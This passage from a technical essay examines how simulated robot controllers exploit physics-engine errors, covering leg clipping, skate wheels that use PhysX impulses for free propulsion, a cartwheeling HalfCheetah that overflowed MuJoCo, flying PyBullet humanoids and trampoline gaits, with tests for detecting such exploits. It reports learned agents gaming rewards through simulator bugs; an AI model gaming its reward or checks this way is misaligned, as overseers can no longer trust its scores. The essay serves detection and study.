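A body can also overlap with itself. The best-known case comes from *AI Learns To Walk*, a 2019 video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet, who used Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games. The public list *Specification Gaming Examples* describes how his creatures pushed one leg into the other and slid along the ground "with phantom forces instead of walking".

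That sentence is the list's only account of the cause. It gives no measurements and does not identify the fault in the engine, so "phantom forces" only describes how the motion looked. The list is more useful for finding cases than as evidence for them. For the soft robots, it gives the 2013 paper as the original source, although the exploit appears only in Lehman and colleagues' account. Another entry describes a 2015 creature that was supposed to cling to a ceiling and instead "found a bug in the physics engine to snap out of bounds", but it doesn't explain the bug.

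As with Sims's jumpers, the forces between two parts of one body should cancel, so the movement has two likely causes. The engine may push the legs apart with unequal forces, which moves the centre of mass directly. Or it may repeatedly push them apart with equal forces because the motors keep forcing them back together. The legs then shake, and friction turns the shaking into travel, as it probably did for the soft robots.

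A few short runs could distinguish these explanations. With gravity and the ground removed, the centre of mass should stay where it is, even when the legs collide. If it accelerates, the engine is applying unequal forces to the colliding legs. If it stays put but the creature slides once the ground returns, friction is propelling the creature, and the source of the energy still has to be found. Turning off collisions between the legs would test whether their overlap matters.

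A robot can jam a part and wriggle along without exploiting an error in the simulated physics. The same list includes a simulated four-legged robot from 2017 that was supposed to carry a ball on its back. It dropped the ball into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor. A real ball could get stuck there too, so the cause looks more like a badly specified reward than a physics error.

### Choosing which parts may collide

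Turning self-collision off removes the energy a controller gains from leg clipping, because overlapping legs no longer exert force on each other. But the controller may then learn gaits in which its legs pass through each other, which a real robot cannot do. Leaving self-collision on rules out such gaits only if the engine resolves the overlaps properly.

Many simulators compromise by not checking some pairs of parts for collisions. VoxCAD skips pairs of voxels within three grid steps of each other, because the elastic material between them already resists overlap. For the rest, it keeps a list of pairs close enough to collide and updates the list before any voxel could have moved far enough for a collision to be missed. Hiller and Lipson wrote the collision code to avoid the large errors of a body passing through itself, but they did not intend it to support scientific conclusions about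 how two soft bodies interact. A gait that depends on parts of a soft robot pushing against one another therefore needs a separate check.

The reward can also discourage self-contact. For a four-legged robot, *Bridge the Gap* (2025) subtracts one point for each self-collision and gives at most two points for matching the commanded horizontal velocity. Such a penalty makes sense even without a bug, since colliding legs can damage a real robot. But it treats a light touch and a deep overlap alike, and it doesn't apply to contacts the engine fails to detect.

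### Penalties on sliding and shaking feet

Many reward functions for legged robots also penalize sliding feet. *Around the World* (2026), on a 270-gram quadruped, subtracts 1.5 times the speed of each foot that is touching the ground. Matching the commanded forward speed earns up to 3 points. If all four feet slid at 0.1 m/s, the penalty would be 0.6, so a controller that glided at exactly the commanded speed would still score 2.4. The penalty would cancel the whole tracking reward only if all four feet slid at 0.5 m/s. It lowers the score for gliding, but training will not replace gliding with another gait unless that gait scores higher.

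A vibrating foot can avoid much of this penalty, which applies only during contact. A foot that touches the ground in one time step out of four incurs about a quarter of the penalty for the same average sliding speed. The same robot's reward also penalizes abrupt changes in the motor commands from one time step to the next, which discourages the controller from commanding the feet to shake. This second penalty does less to prevent vibration caused by the contact model, because a foot that the engine keeps ejecting from the ground can shake while the motor commands stay constant.

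Penalties can also create loopholes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) describes a four-legged robot that could stay in one place and still collect the maximum reward for moving smoothly and keeping its feet from slipping, so the researchers added a reward for starting a step.

Sliding alone doesn't show that the physics is wrong. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a quadruped's feet slipped under the manufacturer's controller when the commanded speed changed quickly. The researchers reduced the top speeds. A slip penalty would penalize this ordinary loss of grip just as it would a glide caused by faulty contact forces.

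### Skate wheels that clipped the floor

A skating robot provides a clearer recent example of an exploit and a test of the fix. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot*, Marot, Bi and colleagues (2026) replaced a humanoid's feet with children's inline skates. The wheels had no motors, so the robot had to tilt its skates and push off sideways, as people do.

The team trained the controller in Isaac Gym, which runs on NVIDIA's PhysX engine. Wheels modeled as detailed meshes touched the floor at several points at once, which slowed their rolling. Cylindrical wheels rolled, but their sharp edges clipped into the floor whenever a skate tilted. PhysX corrected the overlap with artificial impulses, and the controller quickly learned to use them for what Marot and colleagues call "cost-free propulsion". Skaters tilt their skates to push off, so the error occurred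 in the movement that the controller was supposed to learn.

The team chose spheres that matched the curve at the bottom of the real wheels and touched the floor at one point. Capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) would also have avoided the sharp edges, but they would have touched the floor along a line too wide for a thin skate wheel. To check that the controller did not depend on the spherical shape, the team then ran it in MuJoCo with ellipsoidal wheels.

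The controller trained on cylinders seemed to succeed in Isaac Gym, but in MuJoCo it failed almost completely to follow the commanded speeds. This test changed both the engine and the wheel shape, so the failure alone could simply mean that the controller was fragile. But the controller trained on spheres also worked after both changes, and then skated on the real robot without further training, using up to 50% less energy per unit distance than walking. This comparison and the visible edge clipping are strong evidence of an exploit. An energy balance on the controller trained on cylinders would be a more direct test.

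The reward included a bonus for matching the robot's forward speed to its wheels' rolling speed, which was meant to encourage gliding over shuffling, but it did not prevent the exploit. The controller in the cylinder test presumably trained with this bonus too, since that test was one of several that each changed a single part of the method. An impulse that pushes the robot forward also makes its wheels roll faster, so the two speeds still match. *SKATER* (2026), on another skating humanoid, penalizes wheels for sliding sideways along their axles, which would not penalize a forward impulse either. Its developers, too, tested their controller in MuJoCo before using the robot.

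Correcting a wheel model by hand can introduce the same kind of error. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), which trains a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard, reports that rolling friction in Isaac Gym differed from reality and that collision detection was imprecise. To compensate, the researchers applied a random force of 10 to 25 newtons to the board during training whenever it moved faster than 0.3 m/s. In the published formula, the force points in the direction the board is already rolling, so at 1 m/s it adds 10 to 25 watts that don't come from the robot's motors. This cancels the simulator's error if the simulated wheels have too much drag by the same amount. If the excess drag is smaller, the board gets a push it would not get in reality, and the controller can learn to rely on it.

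## A half-cheetah that broke MuJoCo and humanoids that flew in PyBullet

Marot and colleagues could trace their skater's free push to the edge of a wheel. Other cases leave fewer clues, sometimes only a very high score, a strange way of moving and a warning in a log file. The best documented of these is in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021). They were testing how much better a learning method would work if a program, rather than an expert, chose its settings. On one task, the simulated robot moved so fast that MuJoCo's numbers overflowed.

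That task was HalfCheetah, a common test for learning algorithms. The *Half Cheetah* page in Gymnasium, a standard collection of such tests, describes a two-dimensional robot with nine body parts and eight joints. The robot earns reward for moving forward and loses it for moving backward. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so a cheetah that falls on its back can still earn reward if it finds another way to move forward.

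### Tuning until the cheetah rolled

The learning method was PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which trains several neural networks to predict how the body will move. At each step, it uses those predictions to compare many sequences of motor commands, then starts to carry out the best one in MuJoCo. The predictions have errors of their own, but the score depends only on the motion in MuJoCo.

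PETS has about eight settings that matter, such as how quickly the networks learn and how far ahead the planner looks. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them automatically, including population-based training, in which many copies of PETS learn in parallel for 300 episodes. Every five episodes, the program replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth and changes the duplicates' settings at random. It ranks the copies by return, the total reward in an episode, averaged over the last three episodes.

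Automatic tuning raised the final return on HalfCheetah to about ten times what the experts' settings achieved. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it raised the return by a factor of 1.5 to 2. In the most successful HalfCheetah experiment, the five best copies averaged a return of about 50,000. The reward at each step is essentially the forward speed, so 50,000 over 1,000 steps is an average of about 50 m/s, or 180 km/h.

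At that speed, the cheetah cartwheeled continually instead of running. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in a blog post about the same work, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, that the agents discovered cartwheeling by stumbling and flipping over.

One version of the tuning method never found the cartwheel because it sent copies that were doing badly back to an earlier, better state, and a cheetah that had just fallen over was doing badly. The whole population learned to run fast instead, and when this version tuned the planner's settings, most copies scored around 10,000. Zhang and colleagues had added this backtracking to smooth out drops in performance, so it blocked the cartwheel by accident and would also have blocked a sound gait that begins with a fall.

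### What the warning means

Lambert and colleagues give the log message as roughly "Nan, Inf or huge value in QACC at DOF 0", followed by a note that the simulation is unstable and then the simulated time, 40.42 seconds.

QACC is MuJoCo's list of accelerations, with one entry for each degree of freedom (DOF), or independent way the body can move. NaN, "not a number", is what a computer stores when a calculation, such as infinity minus infinity, has no valid result. Inf is infinity. DOF 0 is the first entry, which for the half-cheetah is the horizontal motion of the torso. An invalid value there may come from a fault elsewhere, such as in a leg, because one invalid number spreads to every result that depends on it.

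In the code shown in *Simulation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, each step begins by checking positions and velocities. The engine then computes the accelerations and checks them before integrating. If QACC is the first warning, the positions and velocities had just passed their checks, and the engine computed an invalid acceleration from them.

However, a simulation can pass as valid long after its motion has stopped making physical sense. Zhang and colleagues do not trace the overflow to a particular force, but a toy calculation shows how quickly an error can grow. Some forces in a spinning body grow with the square of its speed. Suppose an error in such a force speeds the body up, so that each time step multiplies the speed *v* by 1 + *kv*. If *kv* starts at 0.1, the speed is about six times too high after ten steps and 70 trillion times too high after seventeen. A check for huge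 numbers would catch only the last few steps.

Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page for users of robot simulators, lists large joint forces, a long time step and severe self-collision as common causes of the warning. The time step seems a likely cause for the cheetah. The standard task uses a 10-millisecond step, in which a body moving at 50 m/s travels half a metre. If the rolling cheetah reaches about half a metre from its centre, it turns by one radian per step, so the engine checks for contact only about six times per turn, compared with about 31 times at a running speed of 10 m/s.

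### What a return of 50,000 measures

When a check fails, MuJoCo's automatic reset puts the body back in its reference position and sets all other state and control variables to zero, including velocities and the clock. For the half-cheetah, the reference position is at the start of the track. The episode continues from there unless the program calling MuJoCo detects the reset.

The reset's effect on the score depends on the surrounding program. Suppose the cheetah averages 50 m/s for 800 control steps of 0.05 seconds, travels 2,000 metres and then triggers the reset. Its return so far is 40,000. If the program stops the episode, it may keep or discard this total. If the program continues and reads the speed directly from the engine, the cheetah keeps its 40,000 and can earn more from a standing start. But if it continues and calculates speed from the change in position, the cheetah appears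 to have moved 2,000 metres backward in 0.05 seconds. The reward for that step is −40,000, which cancels everything earned before.

Zhang and colleagues don't say how they scored these episodes, so it is unclear whether a copy's last scores before the crash counted toward the top five. They mention that copies stopped training because of the error, and they end each curve once a third of the population has stopped. The average of about 50,000 therefore comes from an experiment in which many copies were crashing.

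The speed alone doesn't prove that the physics was wrong. A body moving at 50 m/s has 1,250 joules of kinetic energy per kilogram. Gaining that energy over 40 seconds takes an average of about 31 watts per kilogram, which strong motors could supply, and MuJoCo applies no air resistance unless the user sets a density or viscosity for the air. The cheetah also can't topple sideways, because it moves in only two dimensions. A cartwheel that relies on this would exploit the simplified task rather than an error in the engine.

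Zhang and colleagues write in the text that the cheetah rolls so fast that the simulator breaks, but in a caption they write that the algorithm has found a bug that lets the forward speed grow to infinity. Under the first explanation, the speed may be genuine until shortly before the overflow, whereas under the second, the bug produced some of the speed and the cartwheel is a simulator exploit. An energy balance over the seconds before the warning would help to decide between them. MuJoCo can record kinetic and potential energy if the user turns that option on, but the paper reports no such measurement.

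Lambert and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms can perform much better than expected and that the field needs new benchmarks. The Hopper gains and the fast running gaits support the case for automatic tuning. But the score of 50,000 does not show how well PETS can make the half-cheetah run, and it should not be ranked with scores from episodes in which the physics engine worked. In *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, published on Interconnects, Lambert later discussed the cheetah as an example of simulator exploitation.

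Users can now make this kind of failure harder to overlook. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2024), version 3.2.1 added a setting that turns off the automatic reset, so the invalid numbers stay in the results. mjlab, which is used to train robots, has a *NaN Guard* that users can switch on. By default, it keeps the last 100 simulation states and writes them to disk when an invalid number first appears. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* also suggests ending any simulation that produces an invalid number. This keeps the training going, but without the saved states, a developer may never find out what the controller was doing.

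### Flying robots on the PyBullet forum

A simulated robot can also fly without triggering any warning. In 2021, tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, told PyBullet's developers about a simulated humanoid that had finally learned "Flying". The user had trained it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and a reward for curiosity. An agent usually earns such a reward by reaching situations it predicts badly. A simulated contact error that throws the body about is hard to predict, so an agent trained this way may return to it even if it gains no distance.

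Two other users replied that they had the same problem. One had a robot that flew into the air whenever it started to fall over, but did not say whether the robot had learned to do this. The other was training a four-legged robot to jump, and it had learned to fly instead, apparently by using its motors to overcome gravity. This user asked whether there was a workaround and whether the solver could be changed.

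Erwin Coumans, who created Bullet, replied that the humanoid "can have issues if you are not careful". Among the possible causes, he listed joints hitting their limits, excessive forces or torques, and a time step that is too long. He advised smaller torques and a shorter time step. The thread ends there, with no report that anyone tried his advice and no confirmed diagnosis for any of the three robots, which may have had different faults.

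His suggestions fit together, because each can make a joint overshoot its limit. Suppose a motor applies a torque τ to a resting limb with moment of inertia *I*. Under semi-implicit Euler, the limb turns in one time step by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\tau\,\Delta t^2}{I}$$

At PyBullet's default time step of 1/240 second, a torque of 100 newton-metres turns a light limb with a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg m² by 10 degrees before the engine can respond. If the limb started at its joint limit, it is now 10 degrees past that limit, and the engine has to push it back hard. Halving the torque reduces the overshoot to 5 degrees, and halving the time step instead reduces it to 2.5 degrees.

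As with Sims's jumpers, two body parts pushing against each other should not lift the robot by themselves, but they can drive a foot into the floor. If a robot stays up without touching anything, the engine must be applying a net force to it by mistake.

A torque limit is most useful when it comes from the real motor's specifications, because it then rules out movements the real robot could never make, whether or not they involve a simulator error. Lowering the limit until the robot stops flying is less informative. The fault remains in the simulator even if the weaker robot no longer triggers it, and the robot may also be too weak to make a physically realistic jump.

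### A normal-looking curve and a video

The forum users could see their robots fly, but *EC surprising us again*, a March 2026 post from the University of Tsukuba, describes a robot whose flight did not show in the results. A student was evolving soft robots and planned to use separate populations to make the results more reliable. The supervisor first asked for a simple version with a standard genetic algorithm. The student sent back a graph of the best robot's score in each generation. The score started low, rose and levelled off, as it should when evolution works well.

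The supervisor knew that the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. In the video, the robot exploited a bug in the simulated physics to fly away. The post does not name the simulator or explain the bug, but it clearly documents how someone found it. The graph correctly showed that the search was improving the score, but it could not show what the robot was doing to achieve it.

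Watching the best individual takes little effort, and as Krcah found with his toppling poles, it also reveals faults in the scoring. It is less reliable for small errors, because nobody can see that a robot runs 5% too fast, and a robot that shakes 30 times a second can look still in a video with 30 frames per second. A slow-motion recording that includes every time step makes the shaking visible. It also helps to watch some ordinary individuals along with the best one, and to convert the score into physical units beforehand, because a speed of 180 km/h is easier to judge than a return of 50,000.

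### Following the centre of mass

For a robot in the air, a few measurements can replace the viewer's impression. Without contact, wind or air resistance, gravity is the only outside force. However the robot moves its limbs, its centre of mass keeps a constant horizontal speed, and its height follows

$$z(t) = z_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac12 g t^2$$

where *z₀* and *v₀* are the height and upward speed at the start and *g* is 9.81 m/s². The path is a parabola. With three heights measured at equal intervals δ, the vertical acceleration is

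$$a_z = \frac{z_3 - 2z_2 + z_1}{\delta^2}$$

and it should equal −*g*.

Suppose a humanoid's centre of mass is at heights of 1.50, 1.52 and 1.53 metres in three measurements taken 0.1 seconds apart. It rises 0.02 metres in the first interval and 0.01 in the second, so its acceleration is −0.01/0.1², or −1 m/s². Under gravity alone, the acceleration would be −9.8 m/s² and the third height would be 1.44 metres. The robot is therefore receiving an upward force of 8.8 newtons per kilogram, about 90% of its weight. If it is touching nothing and the simulation doesn't include air, this force is an error.

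A rougher version of the check needs only a video and a stopwatch. If a body spends a time *T* in the air and lands with its centre of mass at the height where it took off, it must have risen by *gT*²/8. One second in the air requires a rise of 1.2 metres. Two seconds require 4.9 metres, so a robot that stays up that long at knee height is hovering.

The test needs the centre of mass of the whole body, because the torso can stay level for a moment while the legs drop. MuJoCo's *API Reference* lists a sensor for this. If the simulation includes air, the tester should turn it off and repeat the flight, since lift and drag also bend the path. Very fast limbs can add a little numerical error even in a good engine. Throwing the same robot with its motors off shows how far the path normally strays.

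A robot will follow a correct parabola even if a faulty contact threw it into the air, as may have happened with Sims's corner-striking jumpers. The forum robot that shot upward as it fell could be another case. The energy balance at takeoff is a better check for such errors than the shape of the flight path.

### Rerunning the gait with shorter time steps

Errors from a long time step should shrink as the step gets shorter. A tester can therefore run a trained controller unchanged at the original time step, half of it and a quarter of it. A gait that doesn't depend on these errors should keep about the same speed. The controller must issue commands at the same interval in every run. Otherwise, the robot would also react faster at the shorter time steps. If the controller issued a command every 50 milliseconds in training, that interval would cover five physics steps of 10 milliseconds, ten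 of 5 or twenty of 2.5.

The numbers below are invented to show the pattern for two robots.

| Time step | Mean speed, robot A | Mean speed, robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1.20 m/s | 3.00 m/s |
| 5 ms | 1.21 m/s | 1.75 m/s |
| 2.5 ms | 1.19 m/s | 1.13 m/s |

Robot A passes. Robot B slows by about 1.25 m/s when the time step is first halved and by about half as much when it is halved again, as expected if the error is proportional to the time step. If the pattern continues, its speed at an extremely short time step would be 2 × 1.13 − 1.75, or about 0.5 m/s. So roughly five sixths of its speed at the original setting came from simulator error. A related test keeps the time step fixed and changes one solver setting.

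The table has to contain averages because contact is chaotic. A foot that lands a fraction of a millisecond later pushes off slightly differently, which changes the next landing. If a difference grew tenfold at every footfall, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ metres would reach a centimetre after 14 footfalls. Two runs with different time steps soon diverge even if both are accurate, so comparing their paths doesn't help evaluate the gait.

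Repeating the same run doesn't help either, because MuJoCo is deterministic and will produce the same path. The tester needs many runs with slightly different starting positions. Suppose robot A's speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. With a single run at each time-step size, a difference of 0.2 m/s could easily appear by chance. With 25 runs at each, the standard error of each mean drops to 0.02 m/s, and a difference of about 0.06 m/s or more would be worth investigating. The tester also needs to count falls separately, because an average that leaves them out can make a failing gait look stable.

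For the cartwheeling cheetah, the tester would also have to freeze the networks that PETS plans with, or PETS would keep learning from the new runs. With a time step of 2.5 milliseconds, the engine would check for contact about 25 times per rotation at 50 m/s, instead of six. If the cheetah still rolled at that speed, the time step would probably not explain its record. Zhang and colleagues report no such rerun.

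A drop in speed is harder to interpret than a steady result. The controller may have a sound gait that works only with the timing it learned, and the contacts may also change. By default, MuJoCo keeps the time constant of its contact springs at or above twice the time step. If a user has asked for a stiffer contact than this allows, halving the time step also makes the floor stiffer. Training the controller a little further at the shorter step helps to separate these explanations. A sound gait should recover most of its speed, while one that relied on the error should not.

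## One quadruped task under several contact models

Halving the time step tests a gait against one source of error, but it doesn't change the contact model. A contact model can be wrong however small the time step is, for example by making a concrete floor as springy as a mattress. To find out whether a gait depends on such an error, a tester has to run it under a different contact model.

A group at ETH Zürich trained a simulated four-legged robot on the same task under four contact models. The experiment appears in the first version, from 2024, of *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* by Schwarke, Klemm and colleagues (2025). The robot earned most of its reward for moving forward at 1 m/s with its trunk level and 45 cm above the ground, and a little more for small motor commands and slow joints. No motor could exceed 20 newton-metres of torque, and a trial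 ended after ten seconds or when the trunk sank below 25 cm. The group ran the training five times for each model, with different random numbers each time.

### Learning from derivatives

Reinforcement learning usually treats the simulator as a black box and learns only from the rewards. A differentiable simulator also computes how much the reward would change if a motor command changed slightly, by applying the chain rule backward through every time step.

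The group trained with SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), an algorithm introduced in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022). Derivatives through a long series of footfalls can explode or vanish, so SHAC computes them over a short stretch and uses a second neural network to estimate the reward that comes afterward. On the quadruped task, SHAC reached nearly the same final reward as PPO with far fewer simulated steps.

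Derivatives may also make some exploits easier to find. If the reward rises gradually as a foot moves further into an error in the physics, the derivative gives the direction of that rise, so training doesn't have to find the error by chance.

Contact makes derivatives unreliable, though. If a real foot comes down from height *h* at speed *v* and stops when it lands, its final height is zero whatever *h* is, so the derivative of final height with respect to *h* is 0. A simulator that checks for contact once per time step stops the foot at *h* − *nv*Δt, where *n* is the number of steps before it detects the contact. A foot that starts a tenth of a millimetre higher then stops a tenth of a millimetre higher, so the computed derivative is 1. The training algorithm adjusts the controller as if the starting height affected the final height.

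### Four rules for the same foot

In the formulas below, δ is the depth of penetration, so a negative δ means a gap.

The penalty model is a spring and damper, with friction that grows with sliding speed until it reaches Coulomb's limit. Its common form is

$$f_n = k_p\,\delta + k_d\,\dot\delta, \qquad f_t = \min\left(k_f\,|v_t|,\; \mu f_n\right)$$

where *v*ₜ is the sliding speed and μ the friction coefficient. The group set *k*ₚ to 12,000, *k*_d to 3 and *k*_f to 900. If these are in SI units, a foot that carries 10 kg sinks about 8 mm into the floor. Landing without a bounce would take a *k*_d of about 690, so this floor has almost no damping and returns roughly 97% of the energy of each landing. The grip is loose too. To hold against a sideways load of 20 newtons, the foot has to keep sliding at 2.2 cm/s.

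A stiffer spring would allow less sinking, but the group could not use one because the derivatives quickly grew too large. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* reports a similar problem in MuJoCo, where stiff contact settings lead to wrong derivatives and softer ones greatly widen the sim-to-real gap. To address this, the paper proposes an integrator that adapts its time step.

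The hard model allows either a gap or a force at each contact, and it has no spring constant to choose. An iterative solver finds the impulses. The group added some extra inertia to every body to keep the derivatives stable, so even this simulation is not an exact reference.

Time-of-impact correction deals with the delay between a landing and the next check. The engine estimates when within the time step the foot will touch, and splits the step there:

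$$t_c = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{approach speed}}, \qquad q^{+} = q + t_c\,v^{-} + (\Delta t - t_c)\,v^{+}$$

With the correction, the foot moves at its old velocity *v*⁻ until contact and at its new velocity *v*⁺ for the rest of the step. For example, a foot that starts a 2 ms step 0.5 mm above the floor, moving down at 1 m/s, touches the floor after 0.5 ms and stops there, whereas without the correction it can end the step 1.5 mm deep. The correction also removes the false derivative, because a foot that starts higher lands later, and the two effects on its final height cancel.

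The fourth model, the group's own, keeps the hard solver but multiplies the contact impulses by a smooth function of depth:

$$\sigma(\delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\delta}}$$

With κ at 100 per metre, the factor is 0.5 at the surface and 0.27 when the foot is a centimetre above it, so the floor pushes on feet before they touch it. With κ at 1,000, the factor has already fallen to 0.27 a millimetre above the floor. The group used 100 in most runs and raised κ from 100 to 1,000 during training in others.

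Averaging the hard rule over random variations in the foot's height, with a standard deviation of 1.8/κ (1.8 cm when κ is 100), also gives σ. So training with this model resembles training on a hard floor whose exact height the controller can't count on, even though a force at a distance seems to let the robot hover.

### A gait that needs a springy floor

All four models learned at about the same rate, but the gaits differed.

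| Contact model | Reward in training | Mean penetration | Gait | Rerun under hard contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty spring | Highest | Deepest | Jumps as if on a trampoline | Falls after a few time steps |
| Hard | About the same as smoothed | Shallower than the spring | Walks, sometimes with odd footholds | Trained under it |
| Hard with time-of-impact correction | Little change from hard | Much shallower than plain hard | Little improvement | Not part of the comparison |
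| Smoothed | About the same as hard | Small if κ is large | Smooth walking | Keeps walking |

Schwarke and colleagues attribute the penalty model's higher reward to the jumping, for which the controller used the springiness of the floor. Their rerun under hard contact supports this explanation, because the robot lost its balance almost immediately with a controller trained under the penalty model. Controllers trained under the smoothed model kept walking under hard contact, even with κ at only 100, so changing the contact model does not by itself make a robot fall.

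On a hard floor, the trampoline gait is therefore a simulator exploit, although the evidence is incomplete. A robot that falls within a few time steps has hardly begun a stride, so its fall shows that the controller depended on soft contact in some way, but not how much of the reward came from the bounce. A more direct test would be to raise the spring's damping in stages, keeping the stiffness unchanged and the time step short enough to simulate the damper accurately. If the bounce earned the extra reward, that reward should shrink as the floor returns less energy.

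Unlike the exploits of Sims's swimmers and the sinking soft robots, this one does not rely on energy created by the simulator, because the spring returns only the energy that the landing put into it. The gait would therefore pass an energy check that includes the energy stored in the floor, and it would also pass a rerun with a shorter time step. The error is in the floor's material, and the gait might work on a real trampoline with the same stiffness.

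Penetration alone is an inaccuracy, not an exploit. The feet also sank further under plain hard contact than under the corrected version, but Schwarke and colleagues report no jumping there, presumably because overlap in a hard model stores no energy for the next step. They blame the odd footholds on misleading derivatives. If so, the footholds reflect a failure to find a better gait rather than an exploit that earns extra reward. They add that a linear estimate of the landing time may have been too crude to help.

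Deep Paper, a site that summarizes research, gives second-hand figures for the 2025 version of the comparison. The soft-contact controller's return dropped 85%, from 2,231 in its own simulator to 325 under hard contact, while the smoothed controller scored 2,255 under hard contact. If the figures are right, the exploit no longer outscored the sound gait, so nobody could have found it by looking for a suspiciously high return.

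### From the smoothed simulator to a real robot

The 2024 comparison took place entirely in simulation. Later that year, *DiffSim2Real* (Bagajo, Schwarke and colleagues, 2024) reported that a physical ANYmal D, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics, walked using a controller trained with smoothed contact.

They first checked the simulator by training controllers in it with PPO, which uses no simulator derivatives, and running them in Isaac Sim, an NVIDIA simulator with hard contact. They moved on to SHAC only after these controllers transferred. That way, if a SHAC controller had failed, they would already have known that their physics could produce transferable gaits.

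SHAC needed more adjustments than PPO. It found a reasonable gait only after the group simplified the robot's inertia and reduced its values. These changes made the simulation less accurate, but the real robot still walked, so this is an example of an error that a controller does not use. The group also changed the reward and limited the motors' torque according to speed. The robot learned only on flat ground, which limited its stepping height and robustness, and it did not walk better than the best conventionally trained controllers. However, SHAC needed less than a tenth as many training samples as PPO.

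The 2025 paper reports that a controller again transferred to a real robot with no further training. In a video on Tech Briefs, *Differentiable Contact Unlocks Real-World Locomotion Control*, the group says it follows velocity commands and withstands disturbances. They believe it is the first legged controller to reach a real robot after learning entirely in a differentiable simulator. Song, Kim and Scaramuzza (2025) had already trained a quadruped with derivatives in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Using Differentiable Simulation*, but Bagajo and colleagues point out that the earlier controller's transfer to hardware relied on a second, non-differentiable simulator for accurate physics.

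Bagajo and colleagues also write that gaits learned with soft contact do not transfer to real hardware. In the earlier work they cite, those gaits failed in a hard-contact simulation and were not tested on a robot. The claim is still a reasonable prediction, since a stiff floor is much closer to hard contact than to an undamped spring.

### Training in one engine, checking in another

A cross-simulator test runs a trained controller, unchanged, in a second simulator or under a second contact model. Roboticists usually call this sim-to-sim transfer. Developers of humanoid controllers now routinely train in a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, such as NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, and then try the controller in MuJoCo before using the physical robot.

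*RL from Physical Feedback* (2025) follows this sequence and cites an earlier finding that MuJoCo's dynamics are closer to reality than Isaac Gym's. *GLoRI* (2026) trained a controller in Isaac Gym for a humanoid that carries boxes and washes dishes, then tested it in MuJoCo. The controller completed 97% of the motions it had trained on, with the humanoid's body parts an average of 4.2 cm from their target positions. It completed 94% of the motions it had not trained on, with an average error of 7.5 cm.

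Other transfers go badly. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to copy 14 recorded human motions and tested it in MuJoCo, which they had not used for training. They counted a motion as a failure if, at any moment, the body was on average more than half a metre from the recording. Training in Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis (another fast simulator) together gave a success rate 52.8% higher than training in Isaac Sim alone. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the controllers trained only in Isaac Sim must have failed at least a third of the time.

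Lei's team matched friction, motor gains, time step and robot description as closely as the simulators allowed. The contact solvers and integrators still differed, so exploits may not explain all the failures.

### What a failure can mean

A controller may fail in the second engine because it relied on a physics error that only the first engine has, or because its gait is sound but tuned too closely to the first engine's friction, motor response or timing. In a hypothetical set of 100 controllers, 10 exploit errors in the first engine. In the second engine, 9 of those 10 fail, but so do 30 of the 90 sound controllers. A failure therefore raises the probability that a controller is exploiting an error from 10% to 23% (9 of 39). That is enough reason to investigate the controller, but not to conclude that it exploits the physics.

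The way the robot fails gives a first clue to the cause. If it keeps its balance and moves its legs as before but hardly travels, it has probably lost a force that was propelling it. A fall is less informative, because almost any mismatch could cause one.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), researchers train a humanoid called Apollo in an Isaac Lab model with no joint friction, no delays and no limits on torque or joint speed, then transfer its behavior to a detailed, validated MuJoCo model of the robot. This is a sensible way to develop a controller, but it would be hard to interpret as a test for exploits because the engine and the simulated robot change together. A tester could first run the simple robot in MuJoCo, and only then add the joint friction and the limits.

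Chance variation between runs can also look like an effect of the physics engine. *PhySA* (2026) tested a training method meant to make a humanoid move more smoothly. In a single MuJoCo run, the method reduced joint acceleration by 59.5%. Three repeats in MuJoCo averaged a reduction of only 7.2%, and three runs in Isaac averaged 2.2%. Neither average was statistically significant. The large gap between the first MuJoCo run and the Isaac average was therefore mostly due to an outlier, not to a difference between the engines.

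If the tester still suspects an exploit after these checks, they can measure the contact forces in the first engine. Marot and colleagues had a visible fault as well as a failed test, because the wheel edges clipped into the floor. Without such a fault, a failure in the second engine shows only that the controller is not ready for a robot.

### What a pass can hide

A pass is useful evidence against an exploit if the engines make different errors. With the same invented numbers, 61 controllers pass and only one of them is an exploit, so a pass reduces the probability of an exploit from 10% to under 2%. That figure depends on the second engine catching nine exploits out of ten. If both engines share the error behind half the exploits, the second engine catches only five, so 65 controllers pass and five of them are exploits. The probability of an exploit is then still almost 8%, only slightly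 below the original 10%.

Two engines can share errors because both simulations often start from the same description of the robot, with the same wrong masses or the same ideal motors. They may use the same time step or treat the same rubber foot as a rigid sphere. It is also hard to tell how much two contact solvers differ. According to MuJoCo's documentation, many popular engines take poorly documented shortcuts, which make it difficult to characterize the equations they solve.

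*GBC* (2025) describes a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid that was trained in Isaac Sim and then worked in MuJoCo, and concludes that the controller "is not overfitted to the Isaac Sim environment". The result supports this for the settings in which the two simulations differed, but the controller could still depend on something they had in common.

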